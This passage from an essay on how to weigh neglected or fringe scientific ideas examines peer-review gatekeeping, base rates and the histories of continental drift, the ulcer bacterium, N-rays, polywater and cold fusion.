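She grants that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, but reasonably replies that bad outcomes are unsurprising given so much hostility. The science blog Nintil, which has its own list of underrated discoveries, suggests how a true idea could end up among the failures. A rejected paper can go to another journal, but an idea that cannot win a grant may never be tested. Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s failing to win grants for the work on messenger RNA that later contributed to Covid vaccines, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. People in that position usually leave, and if she had left, her idea might have looked like another failure for years.

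Some evidence suggests that established scientists keep good work out of their fields without rejecting it. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested something close to this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

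The stars had rarely blocked anyone directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader, and the star's close-knit collaborators could keep them away even after the star died. So the absence of rival ideas from a field is weaker evidence against those ideas than it appears. But the newcomers were working scientists with publications and grants, so their success is weak evidence about the prospects of someone whom every neighbouring field also dismisses. If Gradowski is right that we can't infer much from the failure of fringe theories, then we don't know how often such theories turn out to be right, and we shouldn't assume from this that they often do.

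### Following the rejected papers

Journals keep records of what they reject, which makes it possible to count failures as well as successes. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero obtained the records of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*, in 2003 and 2004. They compared the fates of the accepted manuscripts with those of the rejected ones that eventually appeared elsewhere, as Bloom (2014) explains in *Peer review and gatekeeping*.

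On the whole, the journals judged well. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower or that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review. Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014) quotes Siler calling this "shocking".

The rejection of all of the top 14 papers is less shocking given how few manuscripts these journals accept. They took only 62 of the 808 that were eventually published somewhere. If the editors had picked 62 of those 808 at random, they would still have missed all of the top 14 about one time in three. The result therefore suggests that editors are not very good at spotting outstanding work, especially since appearing in a famous journal should have given the accepted papers an advantage in citations, but it doesn't show that editors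 are biased against such work.

A much larger survey found fewer mistakes. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked authors in 146 ecology journals where they had first sent their papers, and obtained usable histories for 10,580 papers. Only 3.8 per cent of the rejected papers later gained more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them.

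That figure probably makes the editors' judgment look better than it was. Most rejected papers moved to less prominent journals, where fewer people would cite them, and only about a quarter of the authors replied to the survey. Paine and Fox also made a fairer comparison, between papers published in the same journal. Those previously rejected by a journal of similar standing received 16 per cent fewer citations than those submitted there first. So the editors who rejected them had detected a real but modest difference.

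Reviewers' opinions are informative even about rejected papers. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study of leading economics journals by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, who could track rejected papers because economists often post drafts publicly. Among the rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. A funder considering a rejected idea should therefore ask to see the reviews, because a narrow rejection is weaker evidence against the idea than a unanimous one.

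Averages can also hide the outcomes that matter most for a high-stakes bet. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research papers from 2001 and measured novelty by whether a paper's references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Citation counts varied more among highly novel papers than among ordinary ones. Highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited in their field over the first few years, but more likely to be in the long run. They also tended to appear in less prominent journals, so anyone who judged them by their early reception would have undervalued the best of them.

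### How many tested ideas are true?

Citations measure attention, and a false claim can attract a lot of it. A few studies have tried to estimate how often tested ideas are true.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues estimated how probable psychology hypotheses were before anyone tested them. They let researchers bet on whether 44 published findings would hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. The market prices reflected how likely the traders thought each finding was to hold up. Dreber and colleagues used these prices and the statistical strength of the original studies to calculate each hypothesis's earlier probability. The median was about 9 per cent before any testing and 56 per cent after the original positive result.

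New ideas succeed much more often in medical trials. Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012) reviewed publicly funded randomised trials that compared new treatments with established ones, and found that the new treatment did better slightly more than half the time. The difference comes from how treatments are selected for trials, not from doctors having better ideas than psychologists. A treatment usually reaches a large trial only after passing earlier tests, which remove most poor ideas. It is also ethical to assign patients at random only when experts are unsure which treatment is better, so treatments already known to be clearly superior aren't tested this way.

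Specialists thought the ideas in both groups were worth testing. The share that turn out to be right is presumably lower among ideas that specialists considered and refused to test, but nobody has measured it.

### What a low base rate does to good evidence

Suppose that 1 per cent of some class of neglected ideas are true, so 10,000 of them include 100 true ones. Suppose also that a sign appears in half of the true ideas and one in twenty of the false ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. (The jump from 9 to 56 per cent in psychology corresponds to a ratio of about 13.) The sign then appears in 50 true ideas and 495 false ones, so an idea with the sign still has only about a 9 per cent chance of being true.

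A second sign of the same strength would keep 25 of the 50 true ideas and about 25 of the 495 false ones, raising the chance that a remaining idea is true to about 50 per cent. As with the twelve researchers' opinions, this works only if the signs are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose the first sign is praise from an eminent scientist and the second is a large grant. If the people who awarded the grant relied only on the praise, the chance stays at 9 per cent. If they also did some checking of their own, so that among praised ideas the true ones were twice as likely as the false ones to get a grant, the chance rises to about 17 per cent.

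The starting point matters just as much. The table shows what the same two signs, assumed independent, do to three different base rates.

| Base rate | After one sign | After two signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Moving an idea to a reference class with ten times the success rate has about the same effect as finding another strong, independent sign in its favour. It is also far easier, because a group only has to compare itself with Capecchi and Karikó instead of De Morgan's paradoxers. A funder can repeat the calculation with several reference classes to see whether the bet is still worthwhile at the lower success rates. If it is worthwhile only at a 10 per cent success rate, the group should be able to name the earlier ideas that justify that figure, including the ones that failed.

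## Why were continental drift and the ulcer bacterium resisted, and what changed minds?

Any group with a neglected idea can compare itself with Alfred Wegener, who argued that continents move, or Barry Marshall, who argued that bacteria cause ulcers. Both were right, though most of their field disagreed with them. Despite the fame of such cases, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) calls it quite rare for scientists to abandon or ignore a correct hypothesis prematurely. Its most prominent examples are these two and Gregor Mendel's genetics. We can judge the doubters more fairly by taking the evidence in the order it arrived and asking what a sensible outsider should have thought at each date, without knowing the outcome.

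### Wegener's case and its problems

Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued in a 1912 lecture in Frankfurt, and at greater length in a 1915 book, that today's continents were once a single landmass. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and the two continents share rock formations and fossils of the same land animals. Ancient glaciers also scratched rocks in places that are now warm and far apart, which makes sense if those places once lay side by side near the South Pole.

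Most geologists already knew about the fossils and thought the animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank into the sea. But land bridges do not explain the glacial scratches (University of Maryland lecture notes). Evidence also suggested that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser rock below, in which case a land bridge should not sink. In another established theory, mountains formed as the Earth cooled and shrank, but geologists had learned that radioactivity keeps heating it. In 1921 the geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building" (quoted in Oreskes 2011, *Plate tectonics*).

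Drift had serious problems of its own. Wegener thought the continents cut through the ocean floor, and he suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides might push them. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak.

Wegener's attempt to measure the movement also failed. He compared the longitudes that expeditions to Greenland had recorded since 1823 and concluded that the island was moving away from Europe, in some periods by more than 30 metres a year. The true rate is about two centimetres a year. Errors in the old longitudes were large enough to explain the whole effect, and better measurements in later decades found no such movement.

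In the late 1920s, a sensible outsider had good reason to think that the southern continents were once connected, but little reason to trust Wegener's account of how they separated. That was quite a good reason to work on the theory, even though it was a poor reason to accept it. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit was one of the people who worked on it. In 1923 he went to South America with a grant from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, compared its rocks with those at home, and found a closer match than Wegener had known.

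Some critics attacked Wegener himself. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes the geologist Philip Lake, who said in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Another critic accused him of starting with an idea and then searching the literature for support. Both were accusing him of motivated belief, and they may have been partly right, since the Greenland figures suggest that he was too ready to believe a number he liked. But CUNY's *Wegener and the Continental Drift Hypothesis Issues* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that each new discovery might modify his conclusions. Whether or not Wegener was biased, Lake's remark didn't help anyone judge whether continents move.

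Not everyone was hostile to continental drift. According to *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007), opinion in Germany ranged from violent rejection, by prominent scientists whose own theories it threatened, to active acceptance of an exciting idea that geologists could test.

### Was the missing mechanism the reason?

Around 1930, the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed an explanation for what moved the continents, but most geologists ignored it. He suggested that radioactive heat makes the rock of the Earth's mantle circulate very slowly, rising in some places and sinking in others, and that the continents ride on these currents, so they would not have to plough through anything. This is close to the modern explanation. Textbooks often say that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents, but if that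 were the reason, Holmes's proposal should have made them more interested.

In her 1999 book *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes concludes that American geologists resisted drift more because Wegener violated their standards of good method than because he lacked a mechanism. Geologists have accepted other things without a known mechanism, such as the ice ages, whose cause they disputed for a century afterward. The Americans thought a scientist should collect facts patiently and consider several hypotheses, and Wegener seemed to them to have started with his conclusion. This explains why the reaction was harsher in the United States than in Germany, and why a better mechanism did little to soften it.

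Still, Holmes's proposal gave people little reason to change their minds. He had designed it to fit the problem, and he admitted that such speculations had no scientific value until independent evidence supported them, which he did not have. His proposal should have persuaded an outsider that drift was physically possible, but whether drift had happened was still an open question, and hardly anyone tried to answer it for the next twenty years. Gradowski notes that few publications on drift appeared anywhere between 1930 and 1960.

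### The magnetic evidence

In the 1950s, physicists studying magnetism in rocks found new evidence. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field, so the rock records the direction of the magnetic pole at that time. British researchers measured rocks of different ages from Britain and found that the pole seemed to have wandered over hundreds of millions of years. This alone did not prove drift, because the pole might have moved while the continents stayed where they were, an explanation the physicist Keith Runcorn favoured at first. But North American rocks gave a different path, offset from the European one by roughly the width of the Atlantic. The Earth has only one north magnetic pole, so the two paths should agree, and they do if the continents are moved together to close the ocean. Runcorn accepted drift in about 1956.

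These measurements were independent of the fossil and coastline evidence, and they could easily have contradicted drift. They should have made an outsider much more confident in it. Most geologists doubted that rocks could keep a faint magnetic record intact for so long, or that the ancient field had the same simple shape as today's. Both doubts were reasonable, and more measurements could resolve them. By the late 1950s it was still defensible not to accept drift, but ignoring it was much harder to justify.

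The decisive test concerned the ocean floor. Survey ships had found that it has magnetic stripes, where the field is alternately a little stronger and a little weaker than average. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms along the mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. Researchers were also establishing that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, swapping north and south. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Cambridge, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, combined these ideas. If Hess was right, rock forming at a ridge would record the field's direction at the time, then split and move apart, so the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other.

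Their widths should also match the dates of the reversals. The distance from the ridge to the edge of a stripe is

*d* = *vt*,

where *v* is the speed at which the sea floor moves away from the ridge and *t* is the time since the corresponding reversal. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so at 4 centimetres a year the central stripe should extend about 31 kilometres on each side. Every older reversal gives another distance that has to fit the same speed.

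*Nature* rejected Morley's paper a few months before printing Vine and Matthews's version, and a second journal also turned it down. Even the published version made little impression at first, because the available surveys were patchy and the dates of the reversals were uncertain. In 1966, Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler examined a survey across a ridge in the South Pacific and found almost perfectly symmetrical stripes. The pattern matched the reversals that other researchers had dated in lava on land, and sediment cores from the sea bed showed the same sequence. Pitman and Heirtzler worked at the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York, whose director had long opposed drift.

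No rival theory gave any reason to expect such a pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider in 1963 gave drift one chance in five and thought a match this good fifty times more likely if the sea floor was spreading than if it was not. The odds for drift would rise from 1:4 to 50:4, a probability of about 93 per cent. Most geologists seem to have reacted roughly this way. According to Gradowski, drift was mainstream by around 1967, as part of the new theory of plate tectonics. Wegener had been right that continents move apart, but wrong about their speed, the forces that move them, and the idea that they plough through the sea floor.

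Pellegrini (2019) argues in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* that evidence is always ambiguous and that controversies end when experts reach a social agreement, not when irrefutable evidence overcomes prejudice. This describes the 1920s reasonably well, since geologists looking at the same fossils reached opposite conclusions. It explains 1966 less well, because people with strong social reasons to resist drift changed their minds within months of seeing the magnetic stripes on the seafloor.

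### Should geologists have worked on drift sooner?

In *Rationality and irrationality in the history of continental drift* (2012), the philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber apply the distinction between acceptance and pursuit to drift. They argue that drift was worth pursuing in the first half of the twentieth century, decades before geologists had to accept it, and that dismissing it as unworthy of pursuit was irrational. On their account, a young theory deserves work if it explains important things and its supporters have some way of tackling its problems. Drift explained the fossils, rocks and glaciers together, du Toit could extend the comparisons, and Holmes had begun to work out a mechanism.

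It is less clear how much extra research in the 1930s would have achieved. The magnetic stripes on the seafloor were undetectable until ships could tow sensitive magnetometers across the oceans, and the United States Navy paid for much of that surveying for its own reasons. The magnetism of rocks on land was more likely a missed opportunity. The Swiss geophysicist Paul-Louis Mercanton suggested using it to test whether continents had moved in 1926, almost thirty years before anyone did this thoroughly. Instruments good enough for weakly magnetic rocks only arrived after the Second World War, but lava is easier to measure. A funder of drift research in 1930 would have done better to pay for Mercanton's test than for another collection of matching fossils.

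### Stomach bacteria before Marshall

Unlike drift, the bacterial theory of ulcers was an old idea that doctors had tried and given up. Researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs in the nineteenth century. In the usual version of the story, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer discredited the theory in 1954, when he found no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people and convinced his colleagues that none could live there. But he had used a stain that does not show these bacteria well. Two researchers in Boston, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, had warned about this stain in 1940 after finding spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, and Palmer cited their paper.

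Radomski and colleagues show that Palmer probably gets too much of the blame. They searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study. Of the 162 papers, 145 contained the word "acid" or a related word, but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail. Palmer's study therefore had few researchers to discourage, although the search can't rule out more interest in bacteria among those publishing in other languages.

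The doctors who lost interest in a bacterial cause had decent reasons. Early in the twentieth century, one researcher linked ulcers to a common gut bacterium, and another, Edward Rosenow, linked them to streptococci living around the mouth. Others could not reproduce either result. Rosenow treated patients by surgically removing the infected tissue, which was dangerous and did not work. Treatments aimed at acid, however, seemed to work. From 1943, surgeons cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, and effective drugs came later. Kimball Atwood, a physician who tells this history on the blog Science-Based Medicine, reports that reducing acid healed over 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent on a placebo.

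The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, and healed again when they restarted. Atwood rightly considers this to have been good evidence for the acid theory at the time, but we would also expect the same pattern if the drugs let the stomach heal while leaving the real cause in place.

Šešelja and another philosopher, Christian Straßer, argue that the bacterial theory still deserved pursuit in the 1950s, even after Palmer. Each of the main objections to it had an answer that researchers could have followed up. The most obvious follow-up was to repeat part of Palmer's study with the silver stain that Freedberg and Barron had recommended. That would have been cheap and would probably have worked, since this kind of stain later showed the bacteria clearly.

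Atwood doubts that anyone could have made the discovery much earlier. He argues that doctors had no simple, safe way to take stomach samples until flexible endoscopes became common in the late 1970s, and that bacteriologists did not know how to grow bacteria that need such specific conditions. He is probably right about growing them, but his point about samples is less convincing because Palmer examined more than a thousand people in 1954.

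### Marshall drinks the bacteria

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, joined him in 1981, and they took samples from 100 patients. All 13 patients with ulcers of the duodenum, the part of the gut just after the stomach, had the bacterium, and so did most of those with stomach ulcers. The first 34 cultures showed no growth after two days, and laboratory staff threw them out. The 35th was left over a five-day Easter holiday, and colonies grew.

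Warren and Marshall described the bacterium in two letters to *The Lancet* in 1983 and published their full results there in 1984. Laboratories elsewhere soon found it too. This was good evidence that the bacterium and ulcers occurred together, but the bacterium might have been moving into stomachs that were already inflamed. It was also odd that so many infected people were healthy. *Is Helicobacter pylori Infection the Primary Cause of Duodenal Ulceration*, a later review, notes that infection is common but that fewer than one person in ten ever gets a duodenal ulcer. A sensible outsider in 1984 would have wanted more research before changing how doctors treat patients.

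Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed, so in mid-1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria himself. A biopsy beforehand had shown that his stomach was healthy. Within about ten days he was vomiting, and another biopsy found the bacteria and gastritis. The experiment showed that the bacterium could infect and inflame a healthy stomach, so it did not depend on earlier damage. Another doctor, Arthur Morris, later did the same, also fell ill, and stayed infected for three years.

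Marshall developed gastritis in the experiment, which can lead to ulcers but usually doesn't, and he recovered quickly. The experiment did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers, although people often remember it that way. A popular article by Pamela Weintraub, for example, is called *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (2010). One man's illness also couldn't show that killing the bacterium would cure anyone else.

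### The relapse trials

If acid was the whole cause of ulcers, a course of antibiotics should make no difference to whether they came back, but if the bacterium was the cause, killing it should keep most of them from ever returning.

Marshall, Warren and others followed 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers in a trial published in 1988. Over a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of the patients who were still infected and 21 per cent of those who were not. But this comparison grouped patients by how their treatment turned out, and those who got rid of the infection might already have been healthier. In 1993, an Austrian team led by Enno Hentschel avoided this problem by comparing patients by their randomly assigned treatment. All 104 patients took an acid-reducing drug. Half also took two antibiotics and half took placebos, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Within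 a year, ulcers came back in 86 per cent of the placebo group and 8 per cent of the antibiotic group. Other trials gave similar results. Relias Media's *Peptic Ulcer Disease in the ’90s*, a guide for doctors, puts the risk of recurrence at 60 to 90 per cent if the infection is not eradicated and under 10 per cent if it is.

In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of experts from outside the federal government, none of them advocates of either view, to weigh the evidence. The panel concluded in *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) that ulcer patients with the infection need antibacterial drugs as well as drugs to reduce acid, whether the ulcer is their first or a recurrence. Acid still does much of the damage, but in most patients the bacterium must also be present for an ulcer to form.

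### Did the medical establishment persecute Marshall?

According to Weintraub, the medical elite were wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Some evidence supports this view. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia refused to let Marshall present his results at its 1983 meeting, and its secretary, Terry Bolin, later compared himself to the manager who turned down the Beatles. Marshall called one group of American sceptics the "Acid Mafia". Walter Peterson, a member of the group, told Good Morning America that Marshall had come across "as a zealot".

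Atwood disputed the popular story in a 2004 essay for *Skeptical Inquirer*, arguing that doctors accepted the theory about as fast as the trials could justify it. The dates mostly support him. Nearly eleven years passed between the first letters and the NIH statement, but researchers first had to find a combination of drugs that reliably killed the bacterium, then recruit patients, treat them and wait at least a year to see whose ulcers returned. The NIH panel met about a year after the Austrian trial appeared. The establishment also didn't shut Marshall out while he waited. *The Lancet* published him, the Australian society accepted his work in 1984, a year after turning it down, and Australia's national medical research council fully funded his research that year. Peterson later wrote a chapter with him.

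Atwood also doubts that doctors were prejudiced against infection as an explanation for disease. During the same period they accepted bacterial causes for Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and toxic shock syndrome, and a viral cause for AIDS. As a medical student in the 1970s, he would have bet that Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis were infections too, but after more than thirty years of searching, researchers had not found an infectious cause for either. Doctors who waited for trials before prescribing antibiotics for ulcers were following a policy that would have served them well with those diseases.

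His argument is weaker for the years before 1979. It explains why acceptance took until 1994, but not why so few people looked for the bacterium in the 1950s, when Freedberg and Barron had already described how to find it.

### Why drift took five times as long

Continental drift took about 55 years to become mainstream, and the ulcer bacterium took about 11. Geologists had much worse tests available than doctors did, though they may also have been more stubborn. Any hospital with an endoscope could look for Marshall's bacterium, and a trial could test the treatment within a few years. For decades, supporters of drift could offer only more of the kinds of evidence that had already failed to persuade people, and Wegener's one attempt at a direct measurement was wrong. Geologists changed their minds quickly once they had a prediction that anyone with the right survey data could check. In both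 fields, the results convinced people who disliked the idea or the person promoting it.

John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, is a third example, and his case shows what can happen to a correct idea without such a test. In 1958 he decided that an infection causes ulcers and began treating patients with a mixture of antibiotics. The biographers Atwood relies on say he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 people with almost perfect results. His notes don't record how each patient did, he never saw or grew the bacterium, and when officials asked which organism he meant, he suggested various known ones without making a strong case for any. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee fined him. Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly but still finds him hard to distinguish from Nicholas Gonzalez, a doctor with an implausible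 cancer treatment who also relied on selected cases, had trouble with regulators and asked for a fair trial.

The Greek authorities were right not to approve the drug on this evidence. But in 1967 Lykoudis asked the health minister for a trial with 100 ulcer patients, half on his treatment and half on the usual one, supervised by the professors who doubted him. He wrote that he could understand why they would refuse to approve the treatment, but not why they would refuse to test it. The authorities still refused, and he died in 1980, two years before Marshall grew the bacterium in culture.

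## Why did polywater die out while cold fusion and facilitated communication kept believers?

Lykoudis asked for a trial and never got one, but other people did test N-rays, polywater, cold fusion and facilitated communication, and the results went against all four. Belief in N-rays and polywater then disappeared within a few years. Cold fusion and facilitated communication still have believers, and research that grew out of cold fusion has recently received government funding. Sincere and capable people promoted all four ideas, so sincerity and ability don't explain the difference.

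### Two errors that died quickly

In 1903 the French physicist Prosper-René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, named N-rays after his university in Nancy. X-rays and radioactivity had been discovered only a few years earlier, so another such discovery seemed quite likely, and Blondlot was a respected experimenter. He detected the rays by eye. In a darkened room, a small spark or a dimly glowing surface seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. More than a hundred scientists reported seeing N-rays, in about 300 papers, but Lord Kelvin and several other well-known physicists could not find them.

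The American physicist Robert Wood, who had also failed to detect N-rays, visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. During a demonstration in which a prism was supposed to bend the rays, Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observers kept reporting the same effect. He also replaced a steel file that was supposed to emit the rays with a piece of wood, and they still reported seeing them. *Nature* published his account that September, and by 1905 hardly anyone outside Nancy believed in N-rays.

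Blondlot never conceded that N-rays didn't exist. When a French journal proposed a test with sealed boxes, only one of which would contain a source of the rays, he refused because he thought the phenomena were too delicate for it. He was reportedly still convinced in 1926. Other physicists abandoned N-rays anyway because they had little reason to continue and could return to X-rays or radioactivity after losing a few months' work.

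The polywater episode lasted about ten years. In 1961 the Soviet physicist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water condensed in very thin quartz tubes seemed to turn into a different substance. Boris Derjaguin, who ran a large laboratory in Moscow, took up the work and reported a syrupy liquid that froze at −40°C or below and boiled at 150°C or above. British and American scientists began making it after he described it at a meeting in England in 1966, and by 1969 newspapers were worrying about a "polywater gap" with the Soviet Union. There was good theoretical reason to doubt it, because if polywater was more stable than ordinary water, as its high boiling point implied, the oceans should have turned into it long ago.

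Chemical analysis settled the matter. Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs found that their samples contained a lot of sodium and chlorine. Rousseau then collected his own sweat after a game of handball and found that it absorbed infrared light much as polywater did. When researchers repeated the original experiments with thoroughly cleaned glassware, the strange properties vanished. In 1973 Derjaguin and a colleague wrote to *Nature* that impurities had caused those properties.

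These critics explained the results as well as failing to repeat them. Wood showed why people in Nancy saw N-rays, and Rousseau showed what was in the polywater tubes. Anyone who still believed in polywater could check the explanation by washing the glassware. The critics of cold fusion also had strong evidence, but they could not offer its supporters a check that simple.

### The missing neutrons

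On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed electricity through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. Their palladium electrode absorbed the deuterium, and the apparatus seemed to give off far more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Fusion reactors have to heat nuclei to millions of degrees to overcome the strong repulsion between them, so a method that worked near room temperature would have been an almost unlimited source of clean energy. According to *Who are you calling a pseudoscientist?* (Gordin, 2021), the University of Utah organised the press conference while peer review was still under way, then flew them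 to Washington to ask Congress for money.

Physicists quickly noticed that the experiment produced far too few neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they release a neutron about half the time. Each fusion yields on average about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat needs

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second,

which should release almost a trillion neutrons every second. Gordin notes that the neutrons from the heat Pons and Fleischmann claimed would have killed them. Anyone who still wanted to explain the heat by fusion therefore needed two unknown processes, one to bring the nuclei together and another to turn nearly all the energy into heat without the usual radiation.

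Most laboratories that tried the experiment found nothing, and others withdrew their confirmations after discovering a faulty neutron detector or a badly calibrated thermometer. Most physicists dismissed cold fusion after 1 May, when scientists from the California Institute of Technology told a meeting of the American Physical Society that Pons and Fleischmann had run too few control experiments and that hot spots in the liquid could have misled them.

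Supporters have a reasonable complaint about those failures. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that most of the early attempts were not really replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy them. The two chemists also said that only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes produced excess heat, while a famous failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested one. If 15 per cent of electrodes work, a laboratory that tests a single electrode will find nothing 85 per cent of the time, even if cold fusion is real. Twenty such failures would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of all twenty failing would be only about 4 per cent (0.85²⁰). But this calculation assumes that all twenty laboratories prepared the palladium properly, and nobody could say what proper preparation was.

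In November 1989, the US Department of Energy's review panel warned that people could dismiss any good experiment that found no cold fusion "as merely not working for unknown reasons". The warning is in the opening passage of the panel's report. One of the panel's chairmen, the Nobel laureate Norman Ramsey, had threatened to resign unless the report began more cautiously. The panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and opposed any special funding or research centres, but it was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments.

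That was a sensible way to reject a claim while leaving room to pursue it. The physicist Julian Schwinger, another Nobel laureate, took a similar view. He asked whether any mechanism could release nuclear energy by manipulating atoms chemically, rather than whether Pons and Fleischmann were right. When he submitted a paper suggesting experiments, the reviewers complained that he had not proved his assumptions, and he resigned from the American Physical Society over what he called their contempt. A writer at *Nature* wondered in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner.

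### Thirty years on the fringe

Mockery probably helped keep belief in cold fusion alive. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides, described its effects in a 1994 essay that Messinger and colleagues quote at length. Refereed journals almost never printed papers on cold fusion, so outsiders didn't criticise the work as they normally would. The researchers felt under siege and rarely criticised each other, for fear of helping their enemies. Crackpots did well in these conditions, which made the more careful researchers look worse.

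Rejected by mainstream science, cold fusion researchers held their own conferences from 1990 and had specialised journals from the mid-1990s. Many adopted a new name for the field, low-energy nuclear reactions. They also found private money, including $5.5 million from a donor in 2012 for an institute at the University of Missouri. The late Michael McKubre, one of the field's most respected experimenters, blamed some of its problems on its own members, writing that researchers, including himself, had concealed results in the hope of fame or wealth. In 2008 he knew of only one team that had tried to copy the original experiment exactly. That team reported success, but if believers had hardly ever tried this themselves, they could not blame outsiders for all the uncertainty.

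Cold fusion supporters' best evidence concerned how much deuterium the palladium contained. Researchers including McKubre and Peter Hagelstein of MIT prepared a survey, the *2004 DOE Summary Paper* (2004), for a second government review. It describes experiments from 1990 and 1991 in which 19 electrodes never reached 0.9 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and none gave excess heat. All 15 that reached 0.95 did, as did about half of those in between. If this pattern is real, it would explain why most laboratories saw nothing. But a measurement error that grows under the conditions needed for high loading could produce the same pattern, so other laboratories needed to check it.

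The 18 reviewers in 2004 were less hostile than cold fusion's reputation suggests. About a third were at least somewhat convinced that the experiments showed nuclear reactions, and nearly all thought funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals. But little public money followed.

### Google's test

In 2015 Google began paying for a new examination of cold fusion, partly because of the long-standing doubts of one employee, Matt Trevithick, who had heard about cold fusion as a student and had worked for a company that helped researchers in the field. He told Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*, that "nothing in science is decided that quickly". Google spent $10 million on a team of about 30 people at several universities and a national laboratory. Most of the leading researchers had no history with cold fusion, and they agreed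 at the start to publish everything, even if they found nothing.

The Google-funded team chose three claims to test. To test whether palladium heavily loaded with deuterium gives off heat, they first had to measure the loading. Earlier researchers had inferred it from the metal's electrical resistance, but the team found errors in this method and instead used X-rays to measure how much the metal had swelled. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the team passed the supposed threshold of 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom only twice in several dozen attempts. So they did not refute the claim about loading, but they gave outsiders reason to doubt earlier groups' measurements of it.

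The other experiments had clearer results. Italian researchers had claimed since the 1990s that some metal powders produce extra energy when heated in hydrogen. To test this, the team built unusually accurate calorimeters, which measure heat, and found no extra energy in 420 tests. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Thomas Schenkel's group repeated a Los Alamos experiment that had reportedly produced tritium, a by-product of fusion, by driving deuterium into palladium with pulses of electricity. They found no extra tritium. Fusion did happen at least a hundred times more often than they expected at such low energies, but it was still extremely rare.

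The team reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion. By then the project had produced ten peer-reviewed publications, including that one, and better ways to measure heat and pack hydrogen into metals, which matter for energy storage and industrial chemistry. This comes close to the "no-lose" experiment that Fischer recommends, because Google's money bought something useful even though the main result was negative.

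In Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*, the physicist Frank Close says that well-established science rules out cold fusion and that he would withdraw his money from any investment manager who funded it. Messinger and colleagues, by contrast, object that the Google team also lacked the full original procedures, so its experiments were only approximations. They are right, but the complaint also counts against cold fusion's supporters, who after thirty years still could not give an outside team a procedure that reliably produced the effect.

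### What the new fusion experiments support

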